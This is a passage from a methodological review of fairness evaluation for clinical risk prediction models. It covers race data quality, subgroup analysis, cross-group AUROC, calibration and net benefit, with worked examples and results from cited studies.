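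However, a small group can score best by chance. The problem gets worse when evaluators summarise many groups in one number, such as the difference between the best and worst. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the usual summaries overstate the true differences, most of all when groups are small. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in each of ten groups, and each group has 20 deaths. The highest and lowest observed sensitivities will typically differ by more than 25 percentage points by chance alone. With 200 deaths in each group, the gap would typically be about 9 points.

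Lum and colleagues calculated exactly how much the measured variance between groups overstates the true variance. On average, the excess equals the average variance that chance adds to each group's result, so an evaluator can estimate and subtract it. They advise against the common alternative of dropping small groups, which can exclude already marginalised people from the evaluation.

### Broad and detailed race categories

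US health records often contain only a broad race category. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examines what this hides, using 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients at the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data. Patients there could choose a broad category such as "Asian" or a more specific one such as "Asian - Chinese". The paper compares four broad groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and 26 detailed groups within them. Within each broad group, patients who had chosen only the broad category formed their own detailed group, which accounted for 92% of visits by white patients, 83% by Black patients, 39% by Asian patients and 9% by Hispanic patients.

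The study covered three outcomes. About 45% of visits led to a hospital stay, about 6% to death in hospital or a move to intensive care within 12 hours, and about 3% to a return visit within 72 hours. Movva and colleagues tested five risk scores: two existing point scores based on vital signs and age, and three statistical models, one for each outcome, that they trained on 64 inputs. Their four measures were AUROC, the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate (the share of events the model misses), and a summary of the trade-off between positive predictive value and sensitivity across all thresholds.

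They then compared how much the trained models' performance varied between broad groups and within them. Variation between broad groups was the standard deviation of a performance measure across the four groups. For variation within broad groups, they calculated the standard deviation across the detailed groups inside each broad group and averaged the four results. Variation within broad groups was larger for 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and in some cases more than twice as large. Because measured performance varies more by chance in small groups, they repeated the comparison after reducing the broad groups to the average size of the detailed ones. Variation within broad groups was still larger for those 9 combinations.

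The model was worse at predicting hospital stays for South American, Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and better for Salvadoran patients. Brazilian patients, whom the database counts as white, got worse predictions than white patients overall for all three outcomes. The hospital admitted them less often than other white patients, and the model underestimated their risk, so it missed more of those who were admitted but raised fewer false alarms. An evaluation with only the four broad categories would have counted the 820 Brazilian patients among about 126,000 white patients.

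The size of a detailed group was not related to performance on any of the four measures for hospital stays or for death and intensive care, which agrees with the evidence from sepsis and mortality models in the previous sections. The share of patients with the outcome correlated with every measure except AUROC. In three of the four broad categories, the same nurse triage rating, which is a model input, corresponded to a different risk of death or intensive care in different detailed groups.

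These results come from one emergency department, so they cannot show how a model would perform for Brazilian patients in Florida, for example. Detailed groups can also be very small. The Cuban group had 250 patients and 779 visits, so a 3% rate of return within 72 hours would give only about 23 events. Evaluators with detailed categories can report both levels, using the broad groups for more precise estimates and the detailed ones to check whether a broad result hides large differences.

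### Errors in recorded race

Any comparison by race assumes that patients' race is recorded correctly. Salhi, Macy and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity*, checked the consistency of these records in 42 Michigan hospitals among patients who visited the emergency department of the same hospital or health system at least twice in three years. The recorded race or ethnicity differed between visits for 1.7% of 403,587 adults and 7.0% of 121,839 children.

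The error was much more common in some groups. White patients accounted for 32% of the adults with inconsistent records and multiracial patients for 18%, but there were 85 times as many white patients as multiracial patients. Dividing the number of adults with inconsistent records by the size of each group gives a rate of about 0.8% for adults first recorded as white, 15% for those first recorded as "other" and 38% for those first recorded as multiracial. A result for multiracial patients in these hospitals would depend heavily on which visit the evaluator took the category from.

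Comparing a patient's records across visits detects only inconsistent entries, so it misses a wrong race that a hospital recorded once and copied forward. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) instead linked the records of 5.86 million US primary care patients to their answers in the census and other Census Bureau surveys. The two sources disagreed for 8.0% of patients with a race or ethnicity in both. Of the patients listed as multiracial in either source, only 0.5% were listed as multiracial in both.

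Some of this probably comes from the forms patients fill in. Of the patients who were multiracial in the census data but had only one race in their health record, 86% attended large practices that had not recorded any multiracial patients. These practices may not have let patients choose more than one race. Ouyang and colleagues do not treat the census answers as the truth, because one person often answers for a whole household and people's view of their own identity can change. Even two Census Bureau surveys taken within a few years of each other disagreed for 5.1% of people.

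The source of race data affected health statistics, especially for small groups. Type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients than among white patients when race came from health records. The difference was 5.5 points with the census categories, which also cover patients whose health record listed no race.

### Patients of unknown race

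In Ouyang and colleagues' data, 19.3% of patients had no race or ethnicity in their health record. When patients were grouped by their census answers, this information was missing for 17.7% of white patients, 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. An evaluator who dropped patients of unknown race would lose about a third of the Asian patients and could not detect this from the health records alone.

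Evaluators should therefore keep patients of unknown race as a separate group and report results for them. Their records may also be incomplete in other ways, as in the BE-FAIR study, and this may make a model work poorly for them. Merging them with "other" mixes people who gave an answer outside the listed categories with people who gave none. Movva and colleagues' comparison of 26 detailed groups covers about 390,000 of the study's 418,000 visits, so it apparently leaves out about 28,000 visits by patients of other or unknown race.

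The unknown group contains patients whose race a hospital did not record, so its results cannot represent any one race. Among patients with no recorded race, 7.1% of those listed as white in the census data had type 2 diabetes, compared with 13.0% of those listed as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander.

### What recording errors do to a measured gap

Errors in recording patients' groups usually make a gap look smaller if they are unrelated to the model's errors. In the invented example, the model flags 640 of 800 deaths in group A and 120 of 200 in group B. Suppose the hospital records 10% of each group as the other. The recorded group B then includes 180 deaths from group B, of which the model flagged 108, and 80 from group A, of which it flagged 64. Measured sensitivity is therefore 172 of 260, or 66%, in the recorded group B and 79% in the recorded group A. The true gap of 20 points now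 looks like 13. Almost all of the change is in group B, because the 80 misrecorded deaths from group A are a large share of its recorded total.

Errors in recorded race can create a false gap in sensitivity if they are more common among patients the model misses. Suppose true sensitivity is 80% in both groups, with the model missing 160 of 800 deaths in group A and 40 of 200 in group B. Patients with sparse records might be both harder for the model to identify and more likely to have a clerk guess their race. If the hospital recorded 16 of the missed patients in group A as group B and made no other errors, the recorded group B would have 216 deaths, of which the model missed 56. Its measured sensitivity would be 74%, against 82% for group A.

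Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-biasing the Bias*, derived a formula for this distortion. For the share of deaths missed in group B, it is, in a large sample:

distortion = [M(1 − m)e₁ − m(1 − M)e₂] / s

M is the share of deaths missed among all patients, m is the measured share of group B's deaths that were missed, and s is group B's true share of all deaths. The recording error among missed deaths, e₁, is the proportion recorded as group B minus the proportion who belong to it, and e₂ is the same error among flagged deaths. In the second example, M is 0.2, m is 0.26, e₁ is 16/200 or 0.08, e₂ is 0 and s is 0.2. The distortion is 0.2 × 0.74 × 0.08 / 0.2, or about 0.06, which is the difference between the measured 26% and the true 20%.

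Evaluators do not know e₁ and e₂, but they can recalculate the gap for a range of plausible values and check whether it remains. Wastvedt and colleagues did this for a model that predicts osteoporosis in women on Medicare. They estimated each woman's race from her name and neighbourhood, a common approach when records don't include race. When they assumed that errors in the race estimates were unrelated to the model's errors, some differences in false-positive rates remained even if the race estimates had large errors. When they assumed that the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated and that the estimated group sizes were off by 20%, the ranges of possible false-positive rates for all four groups overlapped.

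In their simulations, a larger sample reduced the effect of chance but not this distortion. For small groups, chance was usually the bigger problem. Estimating race from names also works worst for some of the groups with the poorest records. The method's AUROC for identifying a patient's group was 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups in the US, 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

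### Combined groups

A model can work well for women overall and for Black patients overall but badly for Black women. Barocas and colleagues cite a test in which three commercial programs that classify faces by gender made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or on people with darker skin overall. They recommend reporting results both for groups defined by one attribute and for groups defined by a combination of attributes.

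*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) used 4,400 stays from MIMIC-IV, of which 494 ended in death, to test a model that predicts death in intensive care. Patients with a predicted risk above 50% were flagged. The study combined five ethnic categories, two sexes and three types of insurance (Medicare, Medicaid and everything else) into 30 groups.

| | Stays | Deaths | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
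|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Black patients | 472 | 41 | 0.805 | not given |
| Black women on Medicare | 113 | 18 | 0.944 | 0.116 |
| Black women with other insurance | 106 | 5 | 0.400 | 0.188 |
| All white patients | 2,997 | 304 | 0.747 | 0.206 |
| White men on Medicare | 797 | 101 | 0.782 | 0.230 |
| White women with other insurance | 543 | 41 | 0.683 | 0.153 |

The difference between the two groups of Black women is striking, but the 0.400 is based on five deaths, of which the model flagged two. Flagging one more death would have raised it to 0.600, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.77. Al Noman and colleagues call the estimate imprecise. The two groups probably also differ in age, and 16% of the women on Medicare died, compared with 5% of the others.

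Larger groups provide better evidence that grouping patients by a single attribute hides differences. The false-positive rate for patients in the "other" ethnic category was 0.282, but it ranged from 0.211 to 0.371 across four combinations of that category with other attributes, each with more than 100 stays. Each of these four rates was calculated from about 90 to 180 survivors. Sensitivity for white patients varied less, from 0.683 to 0.782 across the four largest combinations.

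All these figures describe the model after the researchers retrained its final layers on equal numbers of patients from each combination. They compared this correction with removing demographic inputs, rescaling the predicted risks, and giving some patients more weight in training. The weighting nearly eliminated false alarms but made the model miss many more deaths.

The study also shows that combining characteristics quickly leaves few patients and deaths in each group. The median combination had about 45 stays and five deaths, and 13 of the 30 combinations had fewer than five deaths. Adding three age bands would split the same deaths among 90 combinations. Evaluators therefore have to choose a few combinations in advance, based on what they know about the patients and the model, or use a method that searches for them.

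### Finding groups that nobody named in advance

In August 2026, Neher and Wolfson's *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* introduced the "unfairness tree", a method that searches for groups in which a model misestimates risk. The evaluator supplies each patient's predicted risk, outcome and attributes. The program splits the patients in two by whichever attribute best separates those with different errors, then tries to split each part again. The final groups are defined by combinations of attributes, such as women over 70 with low blood pressure.

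The program subtracts each patient's predicted risk from their outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) and averages the differences across the group. If 12% of a group died and the group's average predicted risk was 9%, the discrepancy is 0.03, meaning the model underestimated risk. A patient whom the model correctly rated as likely to die may survive because of treatment, so the program can replace each recorded outcome with an estimate of what would have happened under a reference treatment.

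To test an attribute such as age, the program puts the patients in order of age and compares how the actual deaths and the predicted deaths build up. Suppose there were 100 deaths and the predicted risks also add up to 100:

| | Actual deaths | Predicted deaths | Actual, running share | Predicted, running share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 10 | 15 | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
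| 50 to 69 | 30 | 35 | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| 70 and over | 60 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The test statistic is the largest difference, here 10 points. Because the statistic compares shares, it is zero for a model that underestimates everyone's risk by the same proportion. The test can therefore detect only errors that differ between patients.

Next, the program checks whether chance could produce a difference this large. It shuffles the pairs of outcome and predicted risk among the patients, which removes any link with age, and recalculates the statistic. It does this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The program repeats this test for every attribute and picks the one with the smallest p-value. It stops if that p-value is not below a limit, which is stricter when there are more attributes to test.

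After choosing the attribute, the program tries each possible cut and keeps the one with the largest statistic. In the example, it would separate patients under 70 from the rest. Choosing the attribute first keeps attributes with many possible cuts, such as age, from being selected just because they offer more chances of a large statistic. The program repeats the procedure in each new group, up to five levels deep.

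Neher and Wolfson tested the method on simulated data, where they knew which groups had wrong predictions. They made a model overestimate risk for patients with either of two attributes, and most for patients with both. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients, based on 500 simulations at each level of error. The second column shows what the error would mean for a patient with both attributes and a true risk of 20%.

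| Error | Predicted risk if true risk is 20% | Made any split | Found at least one of the two attributes | Found the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4.8% | – | – |
| Small | 22% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 24% | 35.8% | 24.6% | 2.4% |
| Large | 29% | 94.0% | 92.4% | 29.2% |

The method rarely raised a false alarm and nearly always detected a large error, but even then it identified the combination less than a third of the time. When the model overestimated risk only for patients who had the event, the method made a split in just 16.6% of simulations with a large error. Detection improved with more patients, so a tree that finds nothing in a small dataset is weak evidence that the model works equally well for everyone.

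They then applied it to real patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks that ran from 1990 to 1993. The data covered 30,510 patients who had received one of two drugs. The researchers used a fifth of the data to build six models that predict death within 30 days, three-fifths to search for groups, and the last fifth to check the results. The models had similar AUROCs, from 0.78 to 0.82, and were generally well calibrated overall.

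Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure repeatedly defined groups with different performance, whichever measure the tree used. Most groups combined three or more attributes. One of the most detailed models underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the US who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and whose chest pain took over an hour to ease. It overestimated risk for 5,993 US patients with less severe heart failure and heart damage in certain locations. Few evaluators would have thought to compare these groups. The 17 attributes did not include race, language or insurance, so the tree could not find performance gaps between groups defined by them.

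The search's results for each group agreed well with those in the held-back data, especially after the researchers excluded groups of fewer than 50 patients. Neher and Wolfson still describe the discrepancies as exploratory. The program picks groups because their errors look large, so the same data tend to exaggerate those errors. Barocas and colleagues recommend using such searches to suggest groups, then testing those groups, named in advance, in a separate evaluation.

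## Choosing the measures to compare

A model can perform worst for different groups on sensitivity, positive predictive value, AUROC and calibration. Which measure matters most depends on what staff do with the model's output.

### Starting from the decision

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, analysed three uses of clinical prediction models by examining who acts on the score and the consequences of each kind of error.

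| | Sepsis alert | Readmission programme | Death-risk score in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Nurses, rapid-response teams and doctors at the bedside | Discharge planners and case managers, before the patient leaves | Intensive care doctors, including in talks with families about the aims of treatment |
| Cost of a miss | Late antibiotics and fluids, which can be fatal | The patient goes home without extra support | Staff recognise a decline too late to change the outcome |
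| Cost of a false alarm | Unnecessary antibiotics and blood tests, and staff who start to ignore alerts | Visits and calls for patients who did not need them | Premature talks about the aims of treatment, or more invasive care than the patient needs |
| Measure to put first | Sensitivity, at a fixed alarm rate | Sensitivity | Calibration |

A missed case of sepsis becomes more dangerous with each hour. Roy and colleagues cite a study of septic shock in which each hour's delay in effective antibiotics was associated with a drop in survival of about 7.6%. They want evaluators to hold the alarm rate fixed when comparing sensitivity, because flagging more patients raises sensitivity for any group.

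A readmission programme can tolerate more false alarms, since an unnecessary phone call harms nobody directly. But places are limited, as at Duke's hospitals, and patients from every group compete for them. Evaluators therefore also need to check how the model ranks patients from different groups against each other.

Doctors use the predicted risk itself when they talk to a family about a dying patient. If the model predicts 60% when the true risk for patients in that group is 40%, the family hears too bleak a forecast, even if the model ranks patients perfectly. Roy and colleagues add that the intensity of treatment at the end of life already differs by race without any model, so this kind of error could widen the difference.

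These arguments come from published literature, not from observing staff at work, and a hospital with a different routine may need a different measure. For example, if an intensive care unit reviewed every patient whose predicted risk exceeded 20%, sensitivity at that threshold would matter as well as calibration.

### Formal definitions of equal performance

Researchers have turned these concerns into formal criteria. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means the event happened, F = 1 means the model flagged the patient, R is the predicted risk and G is the patient's group. The vertical bar means "among patients for whom".

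Equalized odds requires the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate in groups a and b:

P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

Predictive parity requires the same positive predictive value:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = b)

Calibration within groups requires that, for every predicted risk r, a share r of the patients with that prediction have the event, whichever group they belong to:

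P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = b) = r

Another criterion, demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. It suits medicine poorly because it does not account for how many patients in each group are ill.

The model in the invented example fails equalized odds because its sensitivity differs between the groups, although its false-positive rate does not. Many studies report only the larger of the two gaps, here 20 percentage points, as the "equalized odds difference". Readers cannot tell from that number which error differs or which group is worse off, so studies should also report each group's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

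A small gap can also come with poor performance for everyone. The weighting nearly eliminated false alarms in the mortality model of Al Noman and colleagues, but median sensitivity across the ethnic groups was only about 0.15 to 0.45, compared with roughly 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other corrections. An evaluator who checked only the false-positive rate would mistake the weighting for a success.

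### Why the definitions conflict

When groups have different event rates, a model with imperfect predictions cannot satisfy all of these criteria at once. Take a group of N patients with event rate p. The model correctly flags N × p × sensitivity of them. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct flag. Dividing the number of false alarms by the N × (1 − p) patients without the event gives the false-positive rate (FPR):

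FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity, the last two terms are the same for both, and any difference in event rates must appear in the false-positive rate. Suppose the PPV is 50% and the sensitivity is 80% in both groups:

| | Event rate 10% | Event rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Events | 100 | 200 |
| Events the model flags | 80 | 160 |
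| False alarms | 80 | 160 |
| Patients without the event | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

Patients without the event are more than twice as likely to get a false alarm in the group with the higher event rate. If the false-positive rate were instead 8.9% in both groups, that group would have 71 false alarms and a PPV of 69%. A flagged patient would then have a 69% chance of the event in that group and a 50% chance in the other.

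Differences of this size occur in real data. In the Boston intensive care benchmark, the death rate was 8.1% among Hispanic patients and 13.8% among Asian patients. With the same PPV and sensitivity, the false-positive rates would have to be 7.1% for Hispanic patients and 12.8% for Asian patients.

For a similar reason, calibration conflicts with giving patients who have the same outcome the same average predicted risk in every group. Suppose patients who die have an average predicted risk of h in every group, and survivors have an average of l. If the model is calibrated, a group's average predicted risk equals its event rate, p, so p = p × h + (1 − p) × l. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = l/(1 − h). The right-hand side is the same for every group, so the event rates must be too. The only exception is a model that gives every patient who dies a risk of 1 and every survivor a risk of 0. Kleinberg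 and colleagues published this result in 2016.

When event rates differ between groups, a gap in one criterion is weak evidence of a fault in the model, because even correct predictions can produce such a gap. Evaluators have to decide which criterion matters most for the decision the model informs, and they should report each group's event rate with every result.

### What AUROC within a group leaves out

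Many studies calculate AUROC separately in each group and compare the values. Each value depends only on how the model ranks patients against others in the same group, which can hide a serious problem. Suppose a model gives these predicted risks:

| | Survivors | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Group B | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Within each group, every patient who dies scores higher than every survivor, so AUROC is 1 in both. But every patient who dies in group B scores lower than every survivor in group A. A programme that helped the highest-scoring patients first would reach everyone in group A, including the survivors, before anyone in group B. Any single threshold low enough to flag the patients who die in group B would also flag all of group A.

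Cross-group AUROC measures this. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, defined it as the chance that a random patient with the event from group a gets a higher risk than a random patient without it from group b:

cross-group AUROC(a, b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Gᵢ = a, Yⱼ = 0, Gⱼ = b)

In the example it is 1 for deaths in A against survivors in B, and 0 for deaths in B against survivors in A. The overall AUROC is an average of the within-group and cross-group values, weighted by the number of pairs. With the earlier group sizes of 8,000 and 2,000 and a death rate of 10%, the weights are:

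| Deaths from | Survivors from | Share of all pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 64% | 100% |
| A | B | 16% | 100% |
| B | A | 16% | 0% |
| B | B | 4% | 100% |

The model's overall AUROC is 0.84, higher than SOFA-2's for predicting death in intensive care, but the model would be useless for group B in any ranking that combines the groups.

Real gaps are smaller. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on 4,658 people from the Framingham heart study to predict coronary disease within ten years. AUROC was 0.768 for both men and women. But the model ranked men who developed the disease above women who did not 79.5% of the time, and women who developed it above men who did not 73.7% of the time. A more complex model gave similar gaps. If the disease is more common in men, some of this difference would appear even with correct risk estimates, so the result does not prove that the model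 underestimated women's risk. However, a prevention programme that used the model to fill limited places would more often pass over women who needed it.

Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, extended the idea to outcomes that happen at different times. They used the concordance index, which is the chance that, of two patients, the one who has the event sooner was given the higher predicted risk. They also showed that raising every prediction in one group improves the ranking of that group's early events against the other group's patients and worsens the reverse comparison. The values within each group stay the same, so evaluators who check only those values cannot detect the shift.

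However, the number of results grows quickly with the number of groups. Four groups give 16 values and 72 differences between them. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest value, but when groups are small, the lowest of 16 will often be low by chance.

### Group-level measures and the PREVENT equations

To get one number per group, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, proposed group-level versions of AUROC and the concordance index. These count every pair in which at least one patient belongs to the group:

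group-level AUROC(m) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0, Gᵢ = m or Gⱼ = m)

In the invented example, group-level AUROC is 0.83 for group A and 0.56 for group B, which shows the problem that within-group AUROC missed. But a low group-level AUROC could mean that the model ranks a group's patients either too low or too high, and only the cross-group values can distinguish the two.

The researchers tested the measures on PREVENT, a set of equations that estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease. They used US health records of 166,088 people with an average age of 54, followed for seven years on average. The outcome they tested was an event caused by clogged arteries, which 1.8% of these people had during follow-up.

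| | Concordance index, within group | Concordance index, group-level | AUROC, within group | AUROC, group-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |
| Private insurance | 0.787 | 0.816 | not given | not given |
| Hispanic | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
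| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |

The model ranked patients about equally well within each racial and ethnic group, but the group-level measures differed more. Wang, Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that within-group results hide disparities.

But the two group-level measures rank the groups in opposite orders. The concordance index is the worst in the table for publicly insured patients and the best for Hispanic and Asian patients, while AUROC gives the reverse. The reversal is hard to explain, because with so few events nearly every pair in either measure consists of a patient with an event and one without, and within groups the two measures never differ by more than 0.02. The paper describes the patterns as "related but not identical" and gives no reason for the reversal. Differences in how long each group was in the records might contribute, since the concordance index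 leaves out pairs in which one patient's follow-up ended before the other's event. One of the calculations could also contain an error.

These results therefore do not establish whether PREVENT ranks Hispanic or Asian patients well against everyone else. The evidence is stronger that it ranks publicly insured patients poorly against each other, because both within-group measures show this. Wang, Hong and colleagues also warn that group-level values are very uncertain for small groups and do not measure calibration.

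### Calibration in each group

Two numbers summarise calibration in a group. Both come from fitting this equation to the group's patients:

log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the predicted risk

The calibration intercept is α when β is fixed at 1. The ovarian tumour model's intercept of 0.81, for example, means that patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 20%. The calibration slope is β when it is estimated from the data, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an α of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%.

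Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, found both kinds of error in models that predict type 2 diabetes within five years. They used records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a British research database, of whom 94.3% were white. A model that did not use ethnicity underestimated risk for Black and Asian people and those of other ethnicities. Adding ethnicity to the model largely corrected this, but its predictions for these groups were still too extreme.

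A model can be wrong over part of its range and still have a good intercept and slope, for example if it underestimates moderate risks and overestimates high ones. Van Calster and colleagues therefore consider a calibration plot the main tool. It shows the observed event rate at each level of predicted risk, and evaluators can draw one for each patient group.

Researchers also summarise the plot in one number. For the expected calibration error, they sort patients into bins by predicted risk and average the gaps between predicted and observed rates. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. In Roy and colleagues' tests on synthetic patients, the maximum was about five times the average, and the patient attributes ranked differently on the two measures. Chance probably explains some of this, since half of the groups had 308 patients or fewer split among ten bins.

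Few studies compare calibration between groups. The review *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) found measures such as accuracy and error rates in 184 cases, but calibration in only nine. *Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023), a review of models built on health records, found 12 studies that used formal fairness measures. Nine of them compared error rates, and one compared calibration.

### The precision-recall area

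Some studies report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every threshold. Supporters argue that this area is more informative than AUROC when events are rare. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, partly because this area leaves out patients the model correctly did not flag.

For comparisons between groups, the bigger problem with the area under the precision-recall curve is that it depends on the event rate. Positive predictive value rises with the event rate at every threshold, so the group with more events gets a larger area even if the model separates patients equally well in both groups. A model that ranks patients at random has an area roughly equal to the event rate. This helps explain why, in the Boston emergency department study by Movva and colleagues, a group's event rate correlated with this kind of measure but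 not with AUROC.

### Net benefit in each group

None of the measures so far puts missed cases and false alarms on a common scale. Net benefit does, using the threshold to weigh them. If doctors are willing to treat anyone with a risk above t, they accept (1 − t)/t false alarms for each case they catch. With N patients, TP correct flags and FP false alarms:

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

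In the invented example, the threshold is 20%, so a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a caught death. Net benefit is 640/8,000 − 720/8,000 × 0.25 = 0.0575 in group A, and 120/2,000 − 180/2,000 × 0.25 = 0.0375 in group B. Treating no one gives 0, and treating everyone would give −0.125 in both groups. The model is therefore worth using in both, although group B gains about a third less. Evaluators usually plot net benefit across a range of reasonable thresholds, a method called decision curve analysis.

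Net benefit works well for choosing between strategies within a group, but less well for comparing groups. Its maximum is the group's event rate, so a group with more illness can reach a higher net benefit. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0 in every group, although it does much more harm where the disease is common.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues corrected for this by adding each group's starting health. Their subgroup net benefit is:

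subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

Here p is the event rate, so 1 − p is the share of people who would be well without treatment. The weight λ is how much the treatment reduces the risk of the event, from 0 for a treatment with no effect to 1 for a complete cure. A group scores 1 if nobody has the event or if everyone who would have had it is cured.

For the diabetes model, the threshold is 15% and λ is 0.58, the reduction achieved by a programme of diet and exercise. The table gives the results per 10,000 people.

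| | White | Other | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody referred to the programme | 9,801 | 9,679 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
| Referral by the model that uses ethnicity | 9,808 | 9,690 | 9,597 | 9,435 |
| Gain | 7 | 11 | 25 | 55 |

The model helped every group and narrowed the gap between white and Asian people by 48 per 10,000, from 421 to 373. Leaving ethnicity out of the model would have reduced the benefit to Asian people by 32. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but made both groups worse off, so an evaluator who looked only at the gap would have counted it as progress.

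Most of the remaining gap reflects how common diabetes is in each group, not how well the model works. The gain in each group is λ times its ordinary net benefit, so the correction changes each group's starting point but not its gain.

When capacity is limited, a programme has to choose between groups. In a second test, on lung cancer screening, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allowed scans for only 3% of people and varied the thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else. The best and worst of the efficient options differed by 0.8 per 10,000 for the whole population, but by 4.2 for the most deprived fifth. A programme could therefore do much more for the most deprived people while doing only slightly less for the population as a whole.

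### When pooled net benefit misleads

Net benefit counts every caught case as equally valuable, whichever group the patient is in. That is wrong if treatment works better in one group than in another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, illustrated the problem with SCORE2, a European model that predicts a first cardiovascular event within ten years. They compared treating people with a predicted risk above 3% with cholesterol-lowering drugs and treating everyone:

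| Net benefit | Men | Women | Both, in equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating by SCORE2 | 0.05885 | 0.03235 | 0.04560 |
| Treating everyone | 0.06045 | 0.02891 | 0.04468 |
| Difference | −0.00160 | +0.00345 | +0.00092 |

The pooled result favours SCORE2, but among men the model does slightly worse than treating everyone, so the conclusion depends on how much a caught case is worth in each sex. In a meta-analysis, the drugs reduced major vascular events by 28% in men and 15% in women, which makes a caught case among men worth about 1.87 times as much as one among women. The pooled conclusion holds at this ratio but would reverse if the ratio were above 2.16, for example if the reduction in women were 12%.

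The researchers chose the 3% threshold to produce this conflict and do not offer the result as advice on treatment. They suspect that the loss among men comes from poor calibration, which recalculating the risks for men could correct. They advise calculating net benefit in each important group and checking whether the differences all have the same sign. If they do, differences in treatment effect cannot reverse the pooled conclusion.

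### Which measure should lead

Researchers disagree about which measures should take priority. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that when resources are scarce, priority should go to criteria that compare patients with the same outcome, such as equalized odds and cross-group ranking. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, reasoning that patients with the same need should have the same chance of getting help, whatever group they belong to. They consider calibration a weaker guarantee, and a model that gave every patient their group's average risk would indeed be perfectly calibrated but unable to identify the sickest patient in the group. They overstate this weakness when they say a perfectly calibrated model could rank patients entirely wrongly, since patients with higher predictions do have more events if a model is calibrated at every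 level of risk.

A model can improve its error rates by misstating risk. If a developer doubled every predicted risk in group B, more of the patients who died would pass the 20% threshold and the gap in sensitivity would shrink, but doctors would see risks twice as high as before. Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag) as optional. They want every evaluation to report AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the event. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues object to strict equality between groups because developers can achieve it by making the model worse for the group it serves best.

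Neher and Wolfson mainly used calibration to search for groups, but accepted that the choice of measure depends on the clinical use. Kallus and Zhou describe a similar view among researchers who would leave calibrated scores unadjusted to give human experts as much information as possible for their decisions. The usual objection is that calibration is too weak a requirement, because ordinary training tends to produce it in every group the developers had data on. This objection has less force when a hospital uses a model built elsewhere, such as the Boston mortality model, which underestimated risk at Stanford.

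Net benefit comes closest to what patients care about, but it depends on an agreed threshold. Comparing groups also requires an estimate of how well the treatment works in each, and these estimates are often poor for small groups. For this reason, Vickers and colleagues (2017, discussed by Wang, Wang and colleagues) recommend starting with the whole population and drawing separate conclusions for a group only when the evidence is compelling. Kerr and colleagues emphasise that groups may differ in event rates, predicted risks and appropriate thresholds, and warn against using the whole population's net benefit curve to infer the result for one group.

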